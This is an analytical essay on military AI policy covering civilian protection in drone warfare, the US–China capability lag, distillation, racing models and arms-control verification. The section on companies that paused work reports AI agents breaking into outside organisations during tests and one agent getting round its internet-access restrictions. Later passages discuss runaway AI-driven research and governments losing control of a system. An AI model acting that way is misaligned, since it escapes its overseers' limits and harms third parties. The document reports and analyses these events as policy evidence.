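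Smaller countries often do have to choose a side, which is the weak point in the middle-power argument. But Lithuania, which borders Russia and relies on its allies for protection, chose its side long ago and still had to decide which interceptor to buy, how many, and from whom.

### What a civilian-protection policy would count

Hegseth asks how quickly a project produced a demonstration, how many people use it, and how soon the newest model arrived. A defence ministry that made protecting civilians the aim of its AI policy would start instead with how often a system attacks the wrong target.

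The hit rate alone doesn't show whether civilians are safer. If pilots lock onto the wrong vehicle one time in twenty, raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent destroys five times as many wrong vehicles per hundred drones, and five times as many right ones. Far fewer drones miss and come down somewhere else, which is good for people living nearby. The overall effect on civilians depends on whether the software changes that one-in-twenty error rate, so somebody has to measure it.

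Ukraine's trials seem to test whether drones can hit their targets. The defence ministry told Defense Daily that each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and strike it. A test for civilian protection would also put a civilian vehicle, such as a bus, on the road. When the Lupynis team demonstrated its drone to NPR, the unarmed drone easily followed an old car driven by an employee. The software recognises vehicles, and the pilot is supposed to know whose they are.

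Other measurements would follow from this one. Testers would check what a drone does after it loses contact with its operator. An expert quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and end up threatening civilians or its own side. Officials would also count the strikes in which software chose the target, and investigate those that killed civilians. To do that, they would need a definition of "autonomous". CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal definition, and that its armed forces used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

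The V2U is the clearest case for collecting such figures. Bondar reports that Russia has kept developing and deploying it even though it has caused civilian casualties. The evidence that it is fully autonomous is strong but indirect, and Kempkey and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed a swarm choosing and attacking targets without any human input. Such disagreements are hard to settle without an agreed way of recording who or what chose a target.

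Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, Ukraine will lose, and nobody will be left to argue about ethics. This is the race argument again, from a country in much more immediate danger than the United States, and it has real force. But the Lupynis leaves the choice of target to a person and is widely used, so Ukraine has been able to get much of the benefit of AI without giving up that check. Interceptors are even easier to accept, because they attack other drones and protect the people underneath. A policy of protecting civilians would include fielding more of them quickly.

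### Whether the largest war should come first

Supporters of the great-power framing can accept most of this and still argue that preventing war between nuclear-armed states should come first. If such a war would kill 100 million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting in a given year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. Both numbers are guesses, but the probability would have to be very small before the danger stopped mattering. Smaller wars also rarely threaten to destroy a whole society far from the fighting, and the Cold War record suggests that great powers can keep them contained.

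Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risks are connected because a small war can start a large one. That argument depends on the weakest part of their evidence. They also leave direct deaths from small wars out of the comparison, treating them as already well established. Those deaths are the most certain harm, so an advocate of civilian protection would put them first.

Preparing for a war over Taiwan mostly requires different spending from preparing for smaller wars. A war over Taiwan would call for submarines, undersea sensors and long-range missiles, while smaller wars call for cheap interceptors, checks on where commercial electronics end up, and people to investigate bad strikes. Kempkey and colleagues recommend conflict management for a crisis between particular countries, and suggest arms control and rules on technology for the general spread of AI weapons. Software that finds submarines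 faster neither manages a conflict nor controls the spread of these weapons.

The cheaper items would take little money from the larger programme. At $15,000 each, the Army's 13,000 Merops interceptors cost about $195 million, roughly the price of 65 Patriot missiles and about 0.02 percent of the regular defence budget requested for 2027. They also save Patriots, which the United States would want in a war with China. A rule that drones must be able to tell a bus from an armoured vehicle would not affect the submarine programme. It would delay some weapons meant for Taiwan, where a landing would bring the fighting into crowded cities, and officials would have to decide how much delay to accept for that protection.

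## Whether a lead in military AI would last

Being ahead in AI is worth the money and the risk only if the advantage lasts long enough to use. A lead can last because the same country stays ahead overall, or because its rival doesn't acquire a particular ability. American companies have stayed ahead since 2023, but they have been much less successful at keeping particular abilities to themselves.

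### How the knowledge gets out

Companies give away a lot of their AI research and models. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on top of them. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

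Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, works even when a company keeps its model's weights secret. A follower needs only an account to send the leading model millions of questions, and it can then train its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it lobbies for tighter chip controls on China. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, but it could have picked that up from conversations people had posted on the web.

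Rivals could also catch up by spying. A spy who steals the plans of a fighter jet still needs a factory to build it, whereas a trained model is a file that runs on any suitable computer. Arbel and Tokson point out that these files sit in networked data centres owned by private companies, which are easier targets than a classified government site.

### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that this would help, and the release showed that it did, though OpenAI said little about its methods. Arbel and Tokson think competitors most needed to know that the idea worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that used the same approach.

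The four-month gap makes DeepSeek look a little faster than it was, because OpenAI's September release included only a preview of o1 and a smaller model, o1-mini. The full o1 came out in December. On an index of general ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, o1-mini scores 136.6 and the full o1 scores 142.7. R1 scores 139.3, though that figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, which may use a slightly different version of the index. The first Chinese model to score clearly above the full o1 seems to have been Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, about seven months after the full o1 came out.

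R1 was also less useful than its fame suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work, but they think two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. So Chinese labs picked up the idea of a reasoning model within months, but took well over a year to build one good enough for paying customers.

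### The measured lag

Some researchers compare countries, while others compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The results overlap because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The main sources are Epoch AI, an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI 2026). The newest figure, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the 2026 figure for general ability is from Epoch AI (2026).

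| Source | Models behind the frontier | Ability tested | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese | General | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, maths | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | To mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
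| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure probably understates how far behind the open models are. Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The best models improve in jumps, so the lag in months depends on which release you count from.

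CAISI's figure is easier to interpret. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time. The gap varies by type of task. The two models were within three percentage points of each other on three maths tests, but GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of difficult hacking problems and the DeepSeek model solved an estimated 32 percent.

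The tests DeepSeek chose put the same model only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that a developer could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

That is a reason to discount the most alarming recent figure. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3 percent behind US models, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one public test, LiveBench. A difference in scores does not show how many months a company needs to close it, and only three of the test's top 15 models were Chinese.

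In cyber operations, a model a few months behind the leaders can lack abilities they have. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The assessment is preliminary and uses few tests.

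Distillation may partly explain Kimi's weakness. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of distilling Anthropic's model. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, but the public versions keep them. If those versions refuse to help with an attack, a rival has no answer to copy.

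The gap has not moved steadily in either direction. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber through most of 2025, and its newer figure is better for open models, but Epoch's October figure, from different tests, is near the top of AISI's earlier range. The technology site Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that curbs on renting chips and defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Even then, the American lead would grow by only a month or two.

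### Leads that have lasted

Rivals have gone decades without some military technologies. The strongest counterexamples Arbel and Tokson see to their own argument are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips. American stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter in 2017. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

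The basic principles of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography are widely known. A photograph of a stealth aircraft shows its shape, but not how to make the coating that absorbs radar or how to fit the panels so closely that the joints don't reflect it. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of tin tens of thousands of times a second, and needs almost perfectly smooth mirrors to direct it. ASML and its suppliers spent decades and billions of dollars learning to do this. Engineers learn much of that skill by doing the work and cannot fully write it down, so a rival that stole every document would still have to train engineers and build the supply chain.

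Language models depend much less on this sort of skill. A company that has the chips can learn a lot from published papers, the outputs of better models and researchers hired from a competitor.

### Which of these military AI resembles

Military AI has some of both, because the software runs on chips and much of it steers machines that somebody has to manufacture.

Chips are the part most like stealth, since the best ones need EUV machines. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory limits Chinese AI much more than talent, data or electricity does. This may be why Chinese companies have followed American ones closely for three years without passing them. Bloomberg Intelligence, however, says that Chinese progress on domestic hardware raises questions about whether export restrictions are useful.

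The chip advantage is smaller for an army than for a company, though, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The American advantage also depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and on factories in Taiwan, which a war over the island could close.

Battlefield data are hard to copy because nobody can get Ukraine's combat footage by querying a chatbot. But drone designs at the front change within weeks, so old footage loses value quickly. Ukraine's and Russia's armies have the most footage, and neither the United States nor China has fought a war like theirs.

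Drone production may be the most durable advantage, because it takes factories, suppliers and trained workers. China, which supplies most of the critical electronics in Russian drones, is probably ahead. The Pentagon's Replicator programme struggled to get enough drones at a reasonable price. Americans who want a lasting lead might therefore gain more by investing in factories than in AI models. Arbel and Tokson similarly suggest that a sustainable lead would depend on chips, data centres and power generation.

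### AI that speeds up its own development

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI may take over AI research. Suppose an American company builds a system that designs and runs experiments as well as its staff do, and sets thousands of copies to work. They produce a better system, which does the next round of research faster. A rival that starts six months later might then be behind by what used to be years of progress, and by the time it copied one model, the leader would have a far better one. The process could end in superintelligence, which could give the leader a military advantage that nobody else has time to counter.

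Whether a small lead grows depends on how much the better AI speeds up the leader's research and how much copying speeds up the follower's. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on Epoch's index, and both countries would otherwise gain 14 points a year, the pace of the best models since September 2024. If the better AI gives the leader an extra 8 points a year and copying gives the follower an extra 4, the gap is 12 points after one year. If both effects stay in proportion to the gap, it reaches 18 points after two years and 27 after three. If the better AI instead adds only 2 points in the first year and copying adds 6, the gap shrinks to 4 points after one year and, with the same proportions, to 2 after two.

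A lead in military AI is more likely to grow if the leading company keeps its best system private, since nobody can distil a model they can't query, and if the follower lacks the chips to run many copies of its own. The lead is more likely to shrink if each improvement is harder to find than the last, if experiments take months however clever the researcher is, or if a spy copies the finished system.

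The lag has been stable for three years, but a lead that stays the same in months can become more important. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. If AI made research ten times faster in both countries, the same lead would equal about 82 points, more than twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. The follower would have to cut its lag to about three weeks to stay as close as it is now.

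Arbel and Tokson doubt that research would speed up so much. Each equal improvement in a model's performance has tended to require multiplying its computing power, so each takes more computing power than the last. They expect hardware, factories and electricity to become the limit, and think China might do better there. Qian agrees that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but argues that electricity is little use without advanced chips. If Qian is right, the limit favours the Americans. But a shortage of chips also slows the leader, so although it protects the existing lead, it makes a runaway lead less likely.

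Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear weapons. According to Arbel and Tokson, many of China's are not on any network, so even very skilled hacking might not disable them. China might also threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished, and the American government could lose control of the system if it rushed to build it.

The argument can't be dismissed, but it depends on two speeds that nobody has measured for an AI system that does most of its own research. Officials who rely on it should at least say how large a lead they need. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which is now seven or eight months at most. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

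### From a better model to a better army

Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon's advantage depends on the lead of the companies that supply its models. But he adds that having the best models is necessary but not enough, because the armed forces must also connect them to their own systems, test them and put them into service. Scharre's point about slow adoption matters here. Grok took more than seven months to reach GenAI.mil after Hegseth announced it, about as long as Chinese companies lag behind American ones. The American lead in models had largely expired before most of the department could use Grok.

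Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside AI companies and to arrange exclusive access to important new models before their public release. Early access would delay distillation, because rivals could not query an unreleased model. He also wants a faster way to adapt each model with fresh data from the theatre of war. Without it, a few weeks of exclusive access would do little for a department that needs months to install a model. The companies would also lose sales during the exclusive period.

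Better models help more with some military tasks than others. The clearest gain in combat so far, the jump in Ukrainian drones' hit rates, came from a cheap guidance module. Once software can keep a drone locked onto a moving truck, a more capable model may add little. Campaign planning might benefit more, but the quality of a plan is much harder to measure.

War games could test how much the lead matters by giving one unit the newest American model and a similar unit a model eight months older, roughly the Chinese lag. If the units did equally well, even after the opposing side had time to adapt, the lead would not matter for that task. Officials could also compare how long each country takes to get a new model to its troops. China's time is difficult to measure because procurement notices show only what its army wants. CSET recommends sustained monitoring of open sources for early signs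 that units are using the systems.

A lead would probably show first in cyber operations, because finding software flaws depends directly on the model. AISI describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, but that time is short and open models are already dangerous. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The American lead would be a military advantage here if the Pentagon used the best models to find and fix its own flaws before attackers could exploit them with open models. It could measure this by counting the serious flaws that remain on military networks six months after a new model comes out.

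## Whether racing makes military AI less safe

A lead of seven or eight months might still be worth having if pursuing it didn't reduce safety. Several researchers have built mathematical models of why it could reduce safety a great deal. In most of these models, each competitor gains a little by being slightly less careful than the other, and both end up taking risks that neither wanted. It is harder to tell whether armed forces behave this way, because budget deadlines and wars also lead people to skip tests.

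### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

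A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 minus e, where e is its enmity toward the other team. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Two teams race with µ set at 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start with full precautions and an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent, which at maximum enmity raises its expected payoff by 0.01. The cut also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so both teams make the cut. As safety falls, a win becomes worth less because the AI may fail, and the teams stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5. Each still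 has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has gone from zero to 50 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, the gain and loss from the first cut are both 0.005, so neither team has a reason to make it.

If the teams can see each other's capabilities and one is 0.3 ahead, the laggard can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. At maximum enmity the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, because the laggard could beat it only by abandoning all precautions, which would certainly cause a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 the leader can choose 0.6. In general the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

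The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in every case. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close, tries to compensate by taking chances. More teams usually raise the risk too. With five teams at maximum enmity and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The risk falls if skill matters more than corner-cutting. With two teams, raising µ from 1 to 2 reduces the 50 percent in the table to zero.

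### When better safety fails to help

Unlike the teams in that model, which choose once, the two countries in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) choose repeatedly. In each period a country can deploy a new technology, deploy a weaker version that it already understands fairly well, or wait until it understands the technology better. The strongest version gives the best chance of winning and the highest risk of a disaster that hurts both countries. A country that waits long enough masters the technology and can then use it without risk.

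Better safety engineering can increase the danger if it makes a risky system just safe enough for countries to deploy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new drone swarm has a 20 percent chance of starting a war by accident, so two countries each use an older system with a 2 percent chance. The total risk is about 4 percent. Engineers then reduce the swarm's risk to 10 percent. Both countries decide that this is good enough and deploy it, and the total risk rises to 19 percent. If the engineers had reduced the swarm's risk to 1 percent before either country deployed it, the total would have been about 2 percent.

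Stafford and colleagues find a jump like this in their calculations. With enmity at 0.3 and one country ahead, the trailing country can refrain from deploying while its strongest version carries more than about a 17 percent risk of disaster per attempt. Below that level, both countries deploy the strongest version they have at every stage, and further improvements do reduce the total risk.

When countries are bitter enemies, they are willing to deploy dangerous military AI anyway, so making it safer mostly helps. This affects the case for sharing safety methods with a rival, as the United States did with its nuclear locks. An official who thinks China is a bitter enemy has more reason to share these methods than one who thinks the rivalry is mild.

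The second result is that the effect of a lead on safety differs between models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is high, a laggard that is not too far behind will gamble on an unsafe version. The risk falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, a tie is the most dangerous position when both sides' capabilities are public. The theory as a whole therefore doesn't support the claim that a bigger American lead would make both sides more careful. A lead of a few months could leave China close enough to gamble, while a lead of ten years might make it give up.

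### When rivals would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses how fast to improve its models, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. There is no danger until the better company's models exceed what safety research can handle. Both companies then face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

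Suppose racing would raise each of two companies' profits by 10 percent a year, and going slowly enough for safety research to keep up would raise them by 5 percent. If the risk of disaster from racing is constant, the companies together do better by racing only if that risk is below 5 percent a year. Above that, both would prefer to go slowly, but they may race anyway. Over a middle range of risk, each will race if it expects the other to race and go slowly if it expects the other to. Racing stops being a stable outcome only when the risk is higher still.

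In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowing about a rival made racing less safe. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so information can only tempt them to take more risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other and can respond to cheating by racing too. Armies also watch each other for decades, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits them better. But a targeting model is easy to hide, so armies may be tempted to race without being able to enforce restraint.

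*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries that might build superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, then works out how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning, for pausing to be in a country's own interest. If it is bad enough, both countries pause. If it is less bad, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other keeps racing. If it is milder still, and the countries are nearly level, both race. The 15 percent comes from surveys of researchers, whose answers vary widely, and nobody has a good way to measure how bad leaders think the catastrophe would be. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

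Such models are now common enough that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as familiar and tries to measure it.

### How well this describes two armies

These models' assumption of enmity between rivals fits military AI. Their assumption of uncertainty fits too, since American analysts can read the Chinese army's procurement notices but can't test its software. Their assumption about the prize fits much less well. In most of the models the race ends when somebody wins, whereas a navy that gets its sonar software a year late hasn't lost for good. A military therefore gains less by skimping on safety, except perhaps on the eve of a war or in a race to superintelligence.

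Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. An accidental war between China and the United States would come close to doing so. If a faulty aircraft kills its own crew, though, the army that built it bears nearly all the harm and should be more careful than the model predicts. If a drone kills civilians in a third country, neither rival suffers much, and both may be less careful than the model predicts. Stafford and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster hurts only the country that causes it, and their main results held.

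The assumption that precautions always reduce performance fits weapons poorly. A drone that can't tell a bus from an armoured vehicle is both unsafe and a bad weapon, so some of the time spent on testing makes it more effective. Scharre points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that militaries often accept heavier or harder-to-use equipment because it is more robust. But an army usually finds out how its weapons perform against a real enemy only when a war starts, so until then a general can mistake a programme that moves quickly for one that produces good weapons.

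The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. An armed force consists of thousands of officials with their own budgets and promotions to think about, most of whom never have to think about China.

### The V-22

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four of them crashed during development, killing 30 American service members. As Scharre recounts, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state. In vortex ring state, a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. This caused a V-22 crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

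The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which he said had mattered more than finishing the tests. The Soviet Union had collapsed more than eight years earlier, and no rival was about to field a better tiltrotor. The military can therefore cut two-thirds of an important set of tests even when it isn't in a race.

This doesn't help the case for the race framing much, though. If a budget deadline could do that, so could a deadline that the secretary of war sets because of China. The problem seems to arise when a deadline is fixed and officials suffer more for missing it than for skipping a test. Competition with a rival is one reason to set such deadlines, and Hegseth has set a great many of them.

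The armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most organisations. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

### American testing since 2025

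The Pentagon was not good at testing AI even before the second Trump administration. Scharre reports that a 2019 RAND review for Congress found the department's AI testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". In 2024 the department's testers issued an AI manual that requires the government to test a model on data the contractor did not train it on, because testing a model on images it has already seen overstates its performance.

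In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to 46 people, about half its previous size. His main stated reasons were to remove duplicated work and get equipment to soldiers faster. Congress created the office in 1983, so he could shrink it but not abolish it.

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth went further and ranked the risk of delay above the risk of "imperfect alignment". The 2024 manual is not a law, so his Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the rule about test data to speed up a project.

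Congress pushed in the other direction. In the defence act that Trump signed in December 2025, it ordered the department to write a security policy for AI within 180 days, covering threats such as model tampering and instructions hidden in the text a model reads. It also told the secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to develop common standards for testing and assessing AI models. Sean Courtney, a Navy officer, compares the two sets of orders in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) and finds that neither includes guidance for the people who buy AI on how to obey both at once.

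He also identifies a way to save time without taking more risk. A new system needs security approval before it can run on a military network. This routinely takes three to six months or longer, while Hegseth's target for new models is 30 days. Each service also sets its own standard for how much evidence it needs to certify an AI system. If the Air Force certifies software that predicts engine failures, the Navy can ignore the certification and start again. A common standard would let the Navy reuse the Air Force's results and test only what differs on a ship.

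The changes to testing are the case here most clearly connected with rivalry, because Hegseth justified the January orders as part of a race. But these are changes to rules and staffing that make it easier to skip a test. A critic would still need to find a system that failed because someone skipped one.

### AI in the war with Iran

Kane and Chaudhry reported that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System during the American campaign, but this doesn't show how much any particular strike depended on the model. An analyst might have used it to summarise reports or to help rank targets, and these uses carry very different risks.

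The most serious allegation is that AI contributed to a strike on a girls' school. That Claude was used in the campaign does not show that software picked the building. An investigator would have to find out how the school got on a target list, how old the information was, and who checked it before the strike. If the information was out of date, a human planner relying on it could have made the same mistake. Software might still have made things worse by producing targets faster than people could check them, but showing that would require the records of the strike.

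Great-power rivalry is a poor explanation for haste in this war, since the enemy was Iran. Commanders had their own reason to hurry, because they had to find launchers before the launchers fired. Rivalry may have mattered earlier, as one of the arguments that helped get them the software.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a false intelligence report had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the intelligence report said the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons.

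Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives more of CNN's account of the false report, which circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when the operation stopped. One source called the report "entirely false".

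The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this, and every later article depends on CNN, so the coverage amounts to one piece of evidence. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed what the cargo was, or which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

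If the account is right, using the chatbot to put its guess into the standard format may have done as much harm as using it to make the guess. A guess that would be easy to recognize in a chat window looks, in that format, like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources, so the officers who receive it have no obvious reason to redo the analysis.

Such mistakes can happen without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. That dispute took weeks, which gave diplomats time to arrange the inspection. In 2026, by CNN's account, officials found the error shortly before troops were due to board. It counts in the military's favour that someone checked the evidence, but that first check came very late.

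Wartime urgency probably explains why commanders acted so quickly, since the war had made everyone alert to nuclear cargo bound for Iran. The analyst may simply have wanted to save some work. The link to rivalry with China is the January strategy, in which Hegseth ordered officials to get AI to three million people as part of a race. CNN reported that different parts of the government had no common standard for checking what these tools produced. The ship incident is thus the best example so far of AI being adopted faster than the checks on it, but it is weak evidence that a race alone was responsible.

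### Companies that stopped

Two AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, even though AI companies compete harder than armies do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026). After Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted some outside evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). In September, another OpenAI agent got round the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident of its new safeguards (Associated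 Press, September 2026).

Neither company waited for the other to agree before pausing, which counts against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. The pauses also fit the models fairly well. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, companies hold back when the danger looks high enough, and a break-in is a vivid sign that it is. They note that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported Amodei's call to slow down, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking Washington to support the tools needed to do so. They also note the suspicion that government limits would mainly protect the leading companies.

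But the companies stopped only after their systems had attacked somebody, and the first pauses lasted only weeks. Competition may well have contributed to the poor isolation of the tests, though the pauses aren't evidence of that. Customers, regulators and reporters were also watching, so the companies had commercial reasons to look careful as well as to hurry.

An army faces less of this pressure because it can classify an accident and has no customers to lose. Its soldiers may die if a weapon fails, which gives commanders a strong reason to care about some kinds of error but a much weaker reason to care about others. Like the companies, the Pentagon could decide in advance which incidents would lead it to suspend a tool, without slowing down everything else. A false report that sends aircraft towards a Chinese ship would be an obvious one to include.

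## Whether rivals can agree limits while they compete

The Pentagon can suspend a faulty tool without asking anyone. Giving up a useful one is harder because a rival may secretly keep its own, and officials such as Cameron Stanley assume that nobody could detect this. Whether they are right depends on what the two countries are trying to limit.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can't count software as they count missiles, and an army can change it overnight.

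Suppose two countries agree that their drones will strike only after a person approves. On Monday an inspector visits a base and confirms that the software on the drones waits for approval. On Tuesday the base loads different software onto all 5,000 drones, which look the same as before.

More frequent and thorough inspections would create another problem. An inspector who reads the drone's software learns how it recognises targets, which is what an enemy needs to know to fool it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare largely because the monitoring that would catch a cheat often makes an honest country easier to attack. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding found something similar in the history of nuclear safety, where countries could share simple safety methods fairly easily, but complex ones required close technical cooperation and a lot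 of trust.

Armies also use some of the same commercial models as businesses. A limit on a shared model would affect all its civilian users, and outsiders would struggle to check whether an army was obeying a limit on its own copy. Private companies developed more than 90 percent of the leading AI models in 2025, according to an analysis from The National Interest that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarises. Inspectors would therefore need access to companies as well as bases.

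Training a frontier model is easier to spot, because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity in a few places. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews want governments to control advanced chips much as they control the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Such controls might help enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but they would do little to restrict a $50 guidance module.

### Limits that need less checking

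Some promises are worth keeping even if the rival breaks them. One is a promise not to let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A leader who broke it would risk destroying his own country through a programming error, so he has little to gain by cheating. The exception is a country that fears a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic launch system, for that reason.

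A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch also leaves a gap. If software reports 200 incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but bases it on the software's report. A fuller promise would also cover early-warning systems, as the National Interest analysis recommends.

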